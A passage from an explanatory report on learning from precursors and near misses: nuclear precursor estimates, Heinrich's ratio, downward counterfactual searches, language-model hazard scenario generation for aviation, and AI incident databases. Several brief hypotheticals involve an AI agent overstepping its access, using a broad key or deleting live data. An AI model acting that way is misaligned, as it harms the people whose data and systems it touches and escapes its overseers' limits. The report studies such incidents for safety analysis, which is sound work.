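The first two routes have a combined probability of 0.325. On the third route, both steps succeed but long-term cooling fails. Giving that failure a probability of about 0.1 brings the total to the published 0.39. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still lists the fire at 0.4, the highest value for any event that did not damage the core.

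The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, analysed the same fire using a comparable tree and reached a figure about a hundred times lower.

| Failure | Original study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure injection | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting probability of core damage | 0.39 | below 0.004 |

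Most of the gap comes from the first row. The crew could have revived one high-pressure system by fitting a short piece of pipe stored nearby. The original study acknowledged that such improvised measures were available but gave no credit for them. Even under the rule "treat the observed failure as having happened", an analyst has to decide whether the failure was final. Basin and colleagues thought that both groups' judgements were subjective and that each group had a consistent bias, since INPO's figures were lower for nearly every event it reassessed.

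### Adding precursors up to an accident rate

If ten events each carry a 0.4 chance of core damage, an analyst would expect about four accidents from ten such events, even if by luck none had followed. This is the reasoning behind the programme's estimate of the accident rate, which Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, express as a sum over the observed precursors:

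accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / reactor-years of operation

Here each p is the conditional core damage probability of one precursor. Three Mile Island had damaged its core, so it counted as 1. Browns Ferry added 0.4. Another 0.25 came from a 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where a failed power supply for instruments stopped the feedwater while other readings falsely showed the operators that the steam generator held enough water. These three values sum to 1.65. The American plants had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979, which gives 3.8 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka used all the relevant precursors and published a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000.

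That was far above the Reactor Safety Study's figure of roughly 1 in 20,000, and the industry objected. INPO argued that the study had added an actual accident to probabilities from events that had ended safely. It also said the analysts had counted partial failures as complete ones. In December 1977, for example, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found in a test that they could not control the speed of two emergency pumps. The study treated the pumps as lost, but INPO noted that both had started. With so few failures on record, one doubtful case could considerably change a system's estimated failure rate.

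Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study, but they were on a separate team. They defended the screening and ranking, but advised readers to treat the overall rate as a rough indicator of past performance. Plants had changed their equipment and procedures in response to the events in the sample, so the old failure rates no longer described them. The study's own preface suggested that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

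### Counting the same accident several times

The sum also has a statistical fault, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses its feedwater once in ten years and has two independent backups, A and B, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100. Core damage requires both to fail, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per year. An analyst who counts every loss of feedwater as a precursor, and treats observed failures as certain, will on average record the following:

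| What happens to the backups | Times per year | Probability of core damage | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | about 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Only A fails | about 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Only B fails | about 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Both fail | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The contributions sum to 4 in 100,000, four times the true rate, because the analyst has counted the same accident in every row, each time at a different stage of completion. A third backup of the same kind would raise the error to a factor of eight. Minarick and Kukielka corrected approximately for multiple counting, and screening out uneventful shutdowns removes the first row, but neither step fully eliminates the error.

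The risk analyst Vicki Bier and others worked on better estimators over the following two decades. One way to remove the bias is to decide in advance which part of the sequence counts as the precursor and assign every later event its ordinary probability, even if that event happened. If the analyst counts only failures of A and assigns B's failure a probability of 0.01 each time, whether or not B failed, the total is 0.001 × 0.01, which is correct. Under this rule, even Three Mile Island would count as less than 1. Wheatley and colleagues make the same point, noting that the plant's relief valve could have closed.

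This correction works only if the ordinary probability for B still applies once A has failed. If a shared fault disables both, 0.01 is much too low, and the analyst has just given less weight to the accident that was the best evidence of that fault. *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) addresses this problem by using copulas to link a safety system's failure probability in normal conditions with its failure probability during an accident, so that poor performance in one setting raises the estimate for the other.

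### How the estimates compare with later accidents

Sattison gives the programme's estimates as 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979 and 1.6 per 10,000 for 1980–1981. No American commercial reactor has had a core-damage accident since Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues counted 3,440 reactor-years of American operation from 1980 onwards, so we can calculate how unlikely it would be to go that long without such an accident at different constant rates.

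| Assumed accident rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 in 1,000 (programme, 1969–1979) | 7.9 | 0.04% |
| 1.6 in 10,000 (programme, 1980–1981) | 0.55 | 58% |
| 0.6 in 10,000 (Wheatley and colleagues, from 1980) | 0.2 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

The 1970s rate clearly did not persist. Either safety improved a great deal, the estimate was much too high from the start, or both. The record is almost useless for choosing among the other three rates, although they differ by a factor of sixteen. Wheatley and colleagues' estimate draws on precursors from the same decades, so the clean record cannot confirm it as a forecast.

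Outside the United States the method looks less reassuring. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues obtained a rate of 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years when they left out the events connected with the 2011 tsunami. Including them raised it almost tenfold. Three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi melted from one cause, and an average over everyday valve and power failures gave little hint of it. (The inputs for these countries were also much cruder than the American ones, because the analysts had converted international severity scores into probabilities.)

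Had the programme existed earlier, its ranking would have given only a weak warning of Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same type stuck open at Davis-Besse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list gives that event a probability of 1 in 1,000, just enough to make it "significant". Of the 36 significant precursors from before the accident, 29 have higher values, so an official working down the list would have reached the stuck valve near the bottom. The description of the event was a better warning than its probability. The probability was low partly because it depended on which further failures an analyst found plausible, and the operators' later mistake would have seemed implausible.

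### The programme today

For a broken safeguard, the NRC's staff apply the thresholds of one in a million and one in a thousand to the increase in the probability of core damage while the safeguard was out of action. They also class events of at least one in 10,000 as "important".

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants issued 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and the remaining 24 yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, though the staff found no statistically significant trend. That count equals the previous record. The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002. In its report to Congress for the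 2025 fiscal year, the NRC recorded no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which include significant precursors.

The 2002 event was at Davis-Besse again. The analysts combined several faults that plant staff had discovered on different dates: cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel's lid, a sump that debris might clog, and pumps that might fail while recirculating water. They rated the combination at 6 in 1,000. NRC staff now routinely look for such overlaps. When a diesel generator fails its monthly test, they may conclude that it had been broken since it last passed. They then search the plant's other reports to see whether, for example, the second generator was under repair for five of those days. If so, neither generator was available for those five days, although no single report described this.

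This is close to composing a scenario, except that the analysts know the faults existed in the same plant at the same time. They can miss faults because they usually look back no more than a year, and because plants don't normally have to report the failure of one of several redundant units.

Analysts can also use precursors to find gaps in their models. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's risk models had not captured 30% of the more serious precursors between 2000 and 2010. These events followed routes that specialists had left out of their trees, even though the industry's models are unusually thorough. This is probably the programme's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to discover dangerous combinations before they cause an accident.

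### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City refinery

Factory safety has an older and simpler way of reasoning from small events to large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Managers commonly drew the ratio as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the small accidents at the base would proportionally reduce the serious ones at the top.

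The evidence for a fixed ratio is weak. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele reported that nobody could find Heinrich's original data. He also noted that Heinrich's "major" injuries included any case that went to an insurer or a state compensation office, so most were far less serious than a disaster. Later editions of Heinrich's book applied the ratio to accidents of the same kind involving the same person. That narrower claim is more reasonable. If someone repeatedly slips on the same stairs, whether he gets a bruise or a broken hip is largely luck. But the narrower claim gives no reason to think that minor injuries on the stairs predict an explosion in another building.

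The standard counterexample is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a distillation tower overfilled it with flammable liquid. A level instrument gave a misleading reading, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old disposal drum whose stack opened to the air, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that the refinery's very low personal injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which a refinery can reduce with handrails and gloves even if its alarms are deteriorating.

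The refinery did have warnings of another kind. The Board found that the same disposal system had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and had released flammable vapour near ground level in six of them. In most of the tower's recent startups, the liquid had risen abnormally high. An analyst could have placed these events on a tree for a vapour explosion and identified what else had to go wrong for one to occur, which for the six releases was little more than a spark.

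Minor injuries can sometimes help predict deaths. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with a greater number of lesser injuries were also more likely to have a death later. Bad management could plausibly raise both. An inspector could use this correlation to decide which mine to visit first, but it does not identify the sequence of failures that would kill someone there.

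The difference between the two approaches is visible in one equation. Suppose small failures come in several kinds, that n is the number of each kind, and that q is the chance that a failure of that kind turns into a disaster:

expected disasters = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + …

Applying Heinrich's ratio across a whole site assumes that every q is 1 in 330. The total number of small failures determines the expected number of disasters only if q is the same for all of them. In the nuclear record, q varies by a factor of 400,000, from one in a million, the threshold for a precursor, to 0.4 for Browns Ferry. Two of the 74 precursors from the past decade account for about 65% of the total risk, so preventing the other 72 would have removed only about a third of it.

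The early figures show the same thing. Plants had no fewer precursors per year in 1980–1981 than in the decade before, but the estimated accident rate fell by a factor of 14. Part of that fall simply reflects the absence of another Three Mile Island. Sattison also attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protection and weaker coupling between the failures. No count of events could have registered that last change. (Sattison warns against reading long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the screening rules and models changed so often.)

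### What the nuclear analysts had to work with

The programme's method depends on conditions that AI analysts mostly lack. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison judges compliance with the reporting law to be "virtually absolute". Much of the reporting on AI failures is voluntary, so an increase in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

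Reactors also change slowly. The programme's engineers could sort more than a hundred of them into a few classes with similar equipment, then use a failure at one plant to learn about others in its class. Even so, repairs and new procedures made some of the 1970s failure rates obsolete within a few years, and AI developers replace their models much faster than that.

The nuclear analysts knew which safeguards could keep each starting event from damaging the core, because the plant's licence documents described them. Readers of an AI incident report often can't tell whether there was a second check or whether it would have stopped the agent. Without that information, an analyst can't say how many more failures an accident would have required, and so can't assign it a conditional probability.

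Finally, the programme could divide by 432 reactor-years to estimate an accident rate. The nearest equivalent for AI agents might be the number of tasks attempted with a given level of access, which developers and their customers rarely publish. Analysts without that number can still use the first half of the nuclear method by recording, for each incident, what failed, which safeguards remained, and what else would have had to go wrong. This produces a list of precursors and their mechanisms, but not an accident rate.

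## Reworking past incidents: worse endings and new combinations

An analyst with a list of AI precursors but no accident rate can still ask how each incident might have ended worse, or which causes from other reports might have combined with it. Researchers have developed methods for answering both questions, the first mainly for natural disasters and the second for aviation. Both methods produce scenarios from real records, but there is much less evidence that either has identified a disaster before it happened.

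### Making the ending worse

A downward counterfactual is a past event reimagined with a worse outcome. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have found that about nine in ten thoughts about what might have been are upward, meaning that people imagine a better outcome. Gordon Woo, of the catastrophe-modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, brought the term into risk analysis. His paper *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019) proposed searching for worse outcomes systematically. Analysts take a notable past event and suggest a change that would have raised the loss by, say, 10%. They keep adding changes that would raise it further until nobody can think of another plausible one.

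Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person suggesting a change in turn. Twenty-eight people tried it at a workshop in Singapore in August 2019. One of their cases was the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, where the government called in the army to help. This was controversial because a military junta had once ruled the country, but the group concluded that rescue and evacuation would have gone much worse without the soldiers. An analyst can therefore construct a worse version of an event by removing something that helped, as well as by adding a fault.

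The changes usually concern an event's timing, its location, the energy it releases or the decisions people make. Changes in timing are often the easiest to justify. The April 2015 Nepal earthquake killed about 9,000 people and wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, but it struck around noon on a Saturday, when schools were closed. Woo estimates that more than 25,000 people might have died if children had been in class, and puts the chance of an earthquake during school hours at about 20%. This is roughly the share of the week that children spend at school, since earthquakes strike at random times.

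If the invented company's agent runs around the clock, moving its mistake from Tuesday morning to Saturday night would be just as easy to justify. But to justify giving the agent a broader key, the analyst would need to know how common broad keys are and whether careless teams tend to issue them to badly behaved agents.

Woo acknowledges that the possible variations of one event run into many thousands, and suggests concentrating on the most plausible, which are the near misses. But few people collect near misses. Woo's earlier *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* gives the example of the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which had last erupted in 1630 but had shown signs of unrest in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s. A standard catalogue of volcanoes, published shortly before the next eruption in 1995, listed the 1630 eruption and none of the unrest. Woo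 treats the three episodes as failed eruptions and calculates

annual chance of an eruption = episodes of unrest per year × chance that an episode leads to an eruption

This is the same reasoning as in the nuclear precursor programme. Woo estimates the chance of an eruption at about 1% a year. With three episodes in a century, that implies roughly one episode in three would lead to an eruption. His estimate is much higher than one based only on the long gap since 1630, but he made it after the eruption had destroyed the island's capital.

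### From the 1833 earthquake to the 2004 tsunami

In 1999, geologists published evidence from coral that an earthquake off Sumatra in 1833 had reached a magnitude of between 8.8 and 9.2. It was little known outside Indonesia, because most of the tsunami's energy had gone into the open ocean south of India and Sri Lanka. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.2 struck about 1,000 km further northwest along the same boundary between tectonic plates. The tsunami killed 230,000 people. Woo argues that an analyst could have got from the first event to the second as early as 1999, in five steps:

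1. Take the top of the estimated range and set the magnitude of the 1833 earthquake at 9.2.
2. Let the rupture extend further northwest, where an earthquake in 1861 had already broken part of the boundary.
3. Move the whole rupture 1,000 km in that direction.
4. Follow the tsunami from there to southeast India, Sri Lanka and Thailand.
5. Add that the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, so the death toll would be catastrophic.

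Conventional modellers had already reached the third step. Three months before the disaster, the US Geological Survey published a hazard model that treated the whole boundary as one source, capable of an earthquake of magnitude 9.2. But the model dealt with ground shaking, and such models did not routinely include tsunamis. A downward search could therefore have helped most with the last two steps, which follow the consequences from one specialism into another. According to Woo, the tsunami took about two hours to reach southern India, so even an improvised system of warning messages might have saved lives there.

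The example doesn't follow Woo's procedure very closely. Multiplying a loss by a thousand takes 73 steps at 10% each, but he takes only five steps to get from a little-known earthquake to one of the deadliest disasters of the century. The third step alone covers 1,000 km. Such a large step is much easier to choose for someone who already knows where the next earthquake happened.

### Rules for the search

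Lin, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, turned Woo's idea into a more formal procedure. Woo was one of the co-authors. They argued that searching until every possibility is exhausted would overwhelm the computers that run hazard models, so they added rules about which changes to allow and when to stop. Their framework has six steps:

1. Choose a past event and record its consequence, such as the number of deaths.
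2. Decide which changes are acceptable. The strictest version allows only changes that leave the event at least as probable as before.
3. Decide when to stop, for example when the ground shakes harder than the building code allows for.
4. Make one acceptable change.
5. Keep the new version only if its consequence is worse than that of the last accepted version.
6. Stop if the limit has been reached, and otherwise return to the fourth step.

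They also listed ten kinds of change, including shifts in time and place, human error, politics, and other events that happen at the same time.

Lin and colleagues' simplest case is the Hotel New World in Singapore, a six-storey building that collapsed at 11:25 a.m. one day in March 1986, trapping 50 people, 33 of whom died. The designers had left the building's own weight out of their calculations, and it had stood for 15 years. Lin and colleagues treated every hour of the day as equally likely for the collapse, then estimated how many people would have been inside at each hour. Between 7 p.m. and midnight, when the nightclub was busy, 300 or more people could have been inside. They estimated a 25% chance of the collapse happening at a busier time that weekend. The example is convincing because the fault was already in the building, so changing the time of the collapse required no further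 failure.

When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, a typhoon was crossing the same island, and earlier researchers had suggested that its winds helped to spread the ash. A little of the ash reached Singapore, more than 2,000 km away. Lin and colleagues simulated the eruption a few days earlier, without the typhoon, and the concentration of ash at Singapore's airport rose to more than five times the present limit for flying. In their model, at least, the typhoon had protected the city, so anyone composing a scenario by adding hazards together would have kept the typhoon and made the outcome milder.

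The rules work less well where probabilities are unknown or extremely small. Lin and colleagues, for example, moved a modest earthquake from southern Malaysia towards Singapore in three steps. The simulated shaking in the city centre rose from 0.125% of the acceleration of gravity to 0.276%, then 3% and finally 10.5%, well above the building code's 4.5%. They allowed these moves because they took every location on the tectonic plate to have "equal, or equally unknown, likelihood". But not knowing which of two places is more likely to have an earthquake is no evidence that they are equally likely.

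Another case was Tropical Cyclone Vamei, which formed in December 2001 so close to the equator that researchers had thought such a storm impossible. It came ashore 60 km from Singapore. Lin and colleagues allowed it to move further south as long as the estimated probability changed by no more than one percentage point. They put the probability of a storm reaching as far south as Vamei at around 1 in 100,000, and of one reaching Singapore at around 1 in a million. The difference is far below one percentage point, so the rule allowed the move, even though it made the event perhaps ten times rarer. The same rule would let an analyst exchange almost any very rare event for any other. Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities would prevent this.

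The framework also lets researchers choose which changes to make and in what order. Two teams could start from the same incident, follow the rules, and end up with quite different disaster scenarios.

### Extending the search to cascades

A cascade is a chain of events in which one failure sets off the next. Gargiulo, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades*, extended the search to chains that combine natural hazards with human failings such as misjudgement, negligence or panic. Their main example is a worse version of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Three of the plant's six reactors were offline for inspection and maintenance when the tsunami hit. If they had been running, the radioactive release might have doubled. If the wind had also blown south, contamination in a river that supplies part of Tokyo's water might have been four or five times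 higher.

From there the scenario depends mostly on how people react. In reality, Britain's chief scientific adviser considered recommending that British citizens leave the Tokyo area but decided against it. In the worse version, foreign governments advise their citizens to leave, some Tokyo residents take this as a sign that they should leave too, and businesses close. Gargiulo and colleagues draw the chain as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events depend on which others. Analysts can assign a conditional probability to each event in such a network.

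They give a 22.5% probability that the reactors are running and the wind is blowing south. They do not show their calculation, but they mention that reactors are typically offline about 10% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.25 is 22.5%. If that is how they got the figure, 0.9 is right for three reactors only if all three always shut down together. If the reactors shut down independently, the chance that all three are running is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the result falls to 18%.

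The larger problem is that the 22.5% covers only the start of the chain. The network also includes rain, contaminated tap water, public fear, an evacuation and the disruption of business, and Gargiulo and colleagues give no probabilities for these. The probability of the full cascade must be lower, possibly much lower, but a reader could easily mistake the one published number for it.

### Foresight or hindsight

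Almost anyone can trace a path to a disaster after it has happened. The cases that Woo and his colleagues offer as evidence for the method look like this when sorted by when somebody wrote down the worse scenario:

| Disaster | Earlier event | When someone described the worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | EgyptAir crash, 1999 | Afterwards |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Sumatra earthquake, 1833 | Afterwards |
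| Flooding of New Orleans, 2005 | Hurricane Ivan, 2004 | Before, by others |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Thai floods, 1995 | Afterwards |
| Camp Fire in California, 2018 | Tubbs Fire, 2017 | Afterwards |
| Covid-19 pandemic | Outbreaks of the MERS coronavirus | Before, with a different coronavirus |
| Turkish earthquakes, 2023 | Kocaeli earthquake, 1999 | Before, for a different fault |

Four of the seven were constructed in hindsight. Woo's path to the September 11 attacks starts with the 1999 EgyptAir crash, in which a pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the Atlantic after leaving New York, and moves the crash closer to the city until the plane hits a skyscraper. One of the intermediate steps cites an aeroplane that came down in Queens two months after the attacks. Woo notes that, according to an aide, Osama bin Laden had the same idea when he heard about the EgyptAir crash. This shows that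 someone could have imagined the attack in 1999, but not that a risk analyst would have picked it out from all the other possibilities.

The New Orleans case is better. When Hurricane Ivan was heading for the city in 2004, forecasters at one stage gave it a 25% chance of hitting as an extreme storm, and people published warnings of severe flooding. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the following year. But all of this happened before Woo proposed his method, so the case supports the idea of learning from near misses more than it supports his procedure for finding them.

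The other two cases come closest to successful predictions by people using the method. A 2017 report for the insurance market Lloyd's, which Woo wrote with two colleagues, included a pandemic caused by "MERS+", a more contagious relative of the MERS virus. Gargiulo and colleagues contrast this with British planning, which had prepared only for influenza. In 2018, Woo and a co-author described how several sections of Turkey's North Anatolian Fault might break together in one huge earthquake. Several sections did break together in 2023, but on the East Anatolian Fault. The 2018 analysis might have been enough to prompt stricter building inspections across the country, but not to warn people in the southeast that the next such earthquake would happen there.

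Woo answers the charge of hindsight by arguing that history is only one version of what could have happened. He says a risk analyst's job is to assess the risk of disasters, not to predict them. If an analyst examines a near miss today, the worse version should not come as a surprise if it occurs later. In some of his examples, the worse version had not occurred when he wrote. In July 2019, for instance, Hurricane Barry reached Louisiana while the Mississippi was in flood, but turned west and brought less rain than forecast. Woo takes this as a warning that a river flood and an early hurricane could together flood New Orleans. He also accepts that nobody could have foreseen the 2004 tsunami in this way without knowing about the 1833 earthquake.

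This answer is right that an analyst in 1999 could have used the available evidence to foresee a possible great earthquake near Sumatra, without any knowledge of the future. But it doesn't explain why the analyst would have chosen that scenario. There were many past earthquakes to choose from and thousands of ways to worsen each one, and Woo picked the earthquake and the changes after he knew the result. None of these papers reports how many equally plausible scenarios a search would have produced for disasters that never happened. Without that number, we can't tell how useful the search would have been to someone with a limited budget for preparing.

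### Recombining causes from many reports

One kind of downward counterfactual already joins separate records. Woo warns against ignoring a combination of events because they have never coincided. In 1783, an eight-month eruption in Iceland sent an acid fog over Europe that caused more than 10,000 additional deaths in England. An influenza pandemic had reached England the year before. If the two events had happened a year closer together, the same population would have faced both at once. Someone still had to think of combining these two events.

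Roberto Pietrantuono, a software engineer at the University of Naples, has tried to automate that choice. His method, evolutionary abduction (EVA), uses a database of incident reports that list causes and outcomes in standard categories. Abduction means reasoning from an effect back to its possible causes. The user names an outcome, and the program generates candidate combinations of causes, scores them, alters the better ones and repeats the process. EVA relies on past reports for this step instead of the system knowledge an engineer uses to draw a fault tree.

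The score is called plausibility. As Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, define it, the program looks at every smaller combination inside the candidate and checks whether it has appeared at least once in the database with the same outcome. For a candidate with p causes,

plausibility = share of single causes seen + share of pairs seen + … + share of p-cause combinations seen

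The last share can only be 0 or 1, because there is only one way to choose all p causes. The highest possible score is therefore p.

Suppose the outcome is the loss of customer records, and the three candidate causes are an overstepping agent, a broad key and an unread alert. The database has reports of lost records that mention each cause, and others that mention each pair, but none that mentions all three:

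| Size of combination | Possible | Already seen with the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single causes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pairs | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1 + 1 + 0, or 2 out of a possible 3. This is the sort of candidate the method should find, a new combination whose parts all have precedents. (Mascia and colleagues also print a second version of the formula, which divides the total number of combinations seen by the total number possible. That would give 6/7 here. The two versions are not equal, and their own worked example uses the first.)

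The score doesn't measure frequency, so a pair of causes that appears in one report counts as much as a pair that appears in a thousand. Mascia and colleagues explicitly describe plausibility as recognizing a precedent rather than estimating a probability. Scores are also hard to compare across candidates with different numbers of causes. A candidate with two causes that have already occurred together with the outcome gets a score of 2, the same as the three-cause example, even though only the three-cause combination is new.

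EVA requires a candidate to differ from every past event by a minimum Jaccard distance, so that it doesn't simply repeat history. The Jaccard distance between two lists is 1 minus the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The default minimum of 0.1 is not very demanding. Suppose a real report lists 13 causes. A candidate that drops two of them is about 0.15 away from the report, so it passes as new even though it is only the old incident with some details missing. It also gets the highest possible score, because every combination in it has a precedent in that report.

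### Testing the method on aviation reports

The same list of causes can fit many different accidents, depending on the order of events and on what caused what. Mascia and colleagues therefore built HaGen (Hazards Generator), which uses a language model to produce both a list of causes and a narrative for a chosen outcome. It attaches a plausibility score and links to the most similar real reports, so a safety analyst can check the scenario against its sources. HaGen is meant to suggest scenarios for experts to review, not to predict how likely they are.

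The reports came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The team drew 10,000 at random, removed those without an outcome, and set aside 1,993 of the remaining 9,964 for testing. Each generated list covered 13 fields, such as weather, phase of flight and the component involved, plus the outcome.

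They compared three small language models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-3.5. They prompted each model both with a description of the fields alone (zero-shot prompting) and with three real reports of the same outcome added as examples (few-shot prompting). They also tested versions of each model fine-tuned, or trained further, on 1,000 of the reports. Each of the 12 resulting configurations produced 20 scenarios for each of ten outcomes.

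The team tested the output for validity and realism. Valid output had to follow the required format, use only permitted categories and match the requested outcome. The team measured realism by the Jaccard distance to the closest of the 1,993 held-out reports, counting a smaller distance as more realistic.

| Model | Invalid, no examples | Invalid, three examples | Distance, no examples | Distance, three examples |
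|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4% | 13% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Ministral | 47% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Phi | 39% | 43% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 97% | 12% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 98% | 81% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 86% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Mascia and colleagues report that adding examples increased the share of valid outputs by about 52% on average. Most of that gain comes from the fine-tuned Llama, which produced almost no valid outputs without examples. Among the models without fine-tuning, the average share of invalid outputs fell only from 30% to 26%, and Llama's rose. Examples had a clearer effect on realism, bringing all three of those models closer to real reports. The best distance in the table, 0.44, is unreliable because it is based on only five valid scenarios out of 200.

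The team chose Llama with three examples and no fine-tuning as the best overall. If a generated list and a real one each have 14 entries, a distance of 0.54 means they share about nine. On this measure HaGen did as well as EVA, two other evolutionary searches and three methods that try to learn causal relationships from the data. All of them beat random selection, and the tests found no significant differences among them. Because the measure didn't separate such different approaches, it may not be very sensitive to whether a scenario makes causal sense.

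EVA did turn out to be the steadiest, so the team built a hybrid, HaGen+, in which EVA chooses the causes and the language model only writes the narrative. EVA tended to drop some outcomes early in its search as candidates for other outcomes took over, so the team had to fix that first. HaGen+ produced no invalid lists, because the language model no longer wrote them. The standard deviation of the narratives' realism scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02. These scores came from BARTScore, a program that rates how closely one text resembles another. The narratives had become more consistent, which is useful, but they didn't necessarily describe more credible accidents.

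No expert judged any of the scenarios, and neither test checks whether the story fits the listed causes. In the paper's example of a real report, the two don't match. The categories describe a flight-control computer that failed during a climb, but the narrative describes a wing-slat problem on the approach to landing.

### Rewarding resemblance

A more basic problem with the realism test is that it scores scenarios by their similarity to existing reports, so a correct but unprecedented scenario does badly. The day before Cyclone Vamei formed, an accurate description of it would have been very different from every storm on record. Mascia and colleagues accept that their measure is conservative in this respect and suggest expert ratings as a remedy, although experts had also thought a storm like Vamei impossible. The measure probably also favors ordinary scenarios, because a combination of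 the most common weather, aircraft and phase of flight will usually be close to some real report.

The choice of outcomes also limits the study. The ten outcomes included an alert from air traffic control, a cancelled flight, a diversion and a declared emergency. The most serious was injury or incapacitation. None was a crash, although the prompt asked the model to describe one. The team notes that people who file voluntary reports have mostly survived, so catastrophes are under-represented in the data.

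The plausibility score doesn't work for catastrophes without any precedent. It counts only combinations that have already appeared with the chosen outcome, so if that outcome has never occurred, every share is zero and sensible sequences of failures score the same as nonsense. An analyst could get around this by first using EVA to look for new combinations that lead to a recorded outcome, such as an agent deleting live data, and then asking a group of engineers to work out, step by step, how that outcome could get worse. The score would support only the first part of such a scenario, and the rest would depend on the engineers' judgement.

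To test either method more fairly, researchers would give it only the reports filed before a certain year, fix the list of scenarios it produces, and then count how many of the new combinations in later reports were on the list. They would also count the scenarios that never came true. Dated AI incident records could be the starting material for this test. Mascia and colleagues describe no split by date, so their test shows that the system can imitate reports much like those it has seen.

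## AI incident records: what they contain and what can be estimated from them

Five public collections of AI incidents could supply dated records for such a test. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) cover almost every kind of failure. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the incidents in the AI Incident Database and gathers none itself. The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only failures that involve AI agents and were disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

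| Collection | Who supplies the records | What one record stands for | Fields on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and specialists, through human editors | An alleged harm or near harm | Optional labels, missing from most records |
| OECD monitor | Software that gathers news articles | An incident, or a hazard that could lead to one | No required field for the mechanism |
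| AIAAIC | The public, through human editors | An incident or controversy that became public | No required field for the mechanism |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incident with new labels | Human or AI, intended or not, before or after release; possible causes from a language model |
| Agent Incident Registry | Curators who search 17 kinds of source | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | The agent's role, its autonomy, the trigger, the safeguards and the outcome |

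In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*), or about four reports per incident. The database's numbering had reached 1618 in the batch that its editor, Daniel Atherton, described in August (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026, covering May to July), and an entry on the database's *Chatbot developers* page appears to be numbered 1783.

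The OECD monitor listed between 17,000 and 18,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, more than ten times as many. Much of the gap probably comes from its broader definition and automatic collection. One entry from that week is a news story about China's Minister of State Security warning of threats from AI. For reasons like this, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left the monitor out of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and used only the two general collections that people check by hand.

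Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records. They linked records that had the same identifier, source or quotation, or a similar title, checked each link by hand, and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Removing duplicates prevents double counting, but it does not show how many events were never disclosed.

### What counts as one incident

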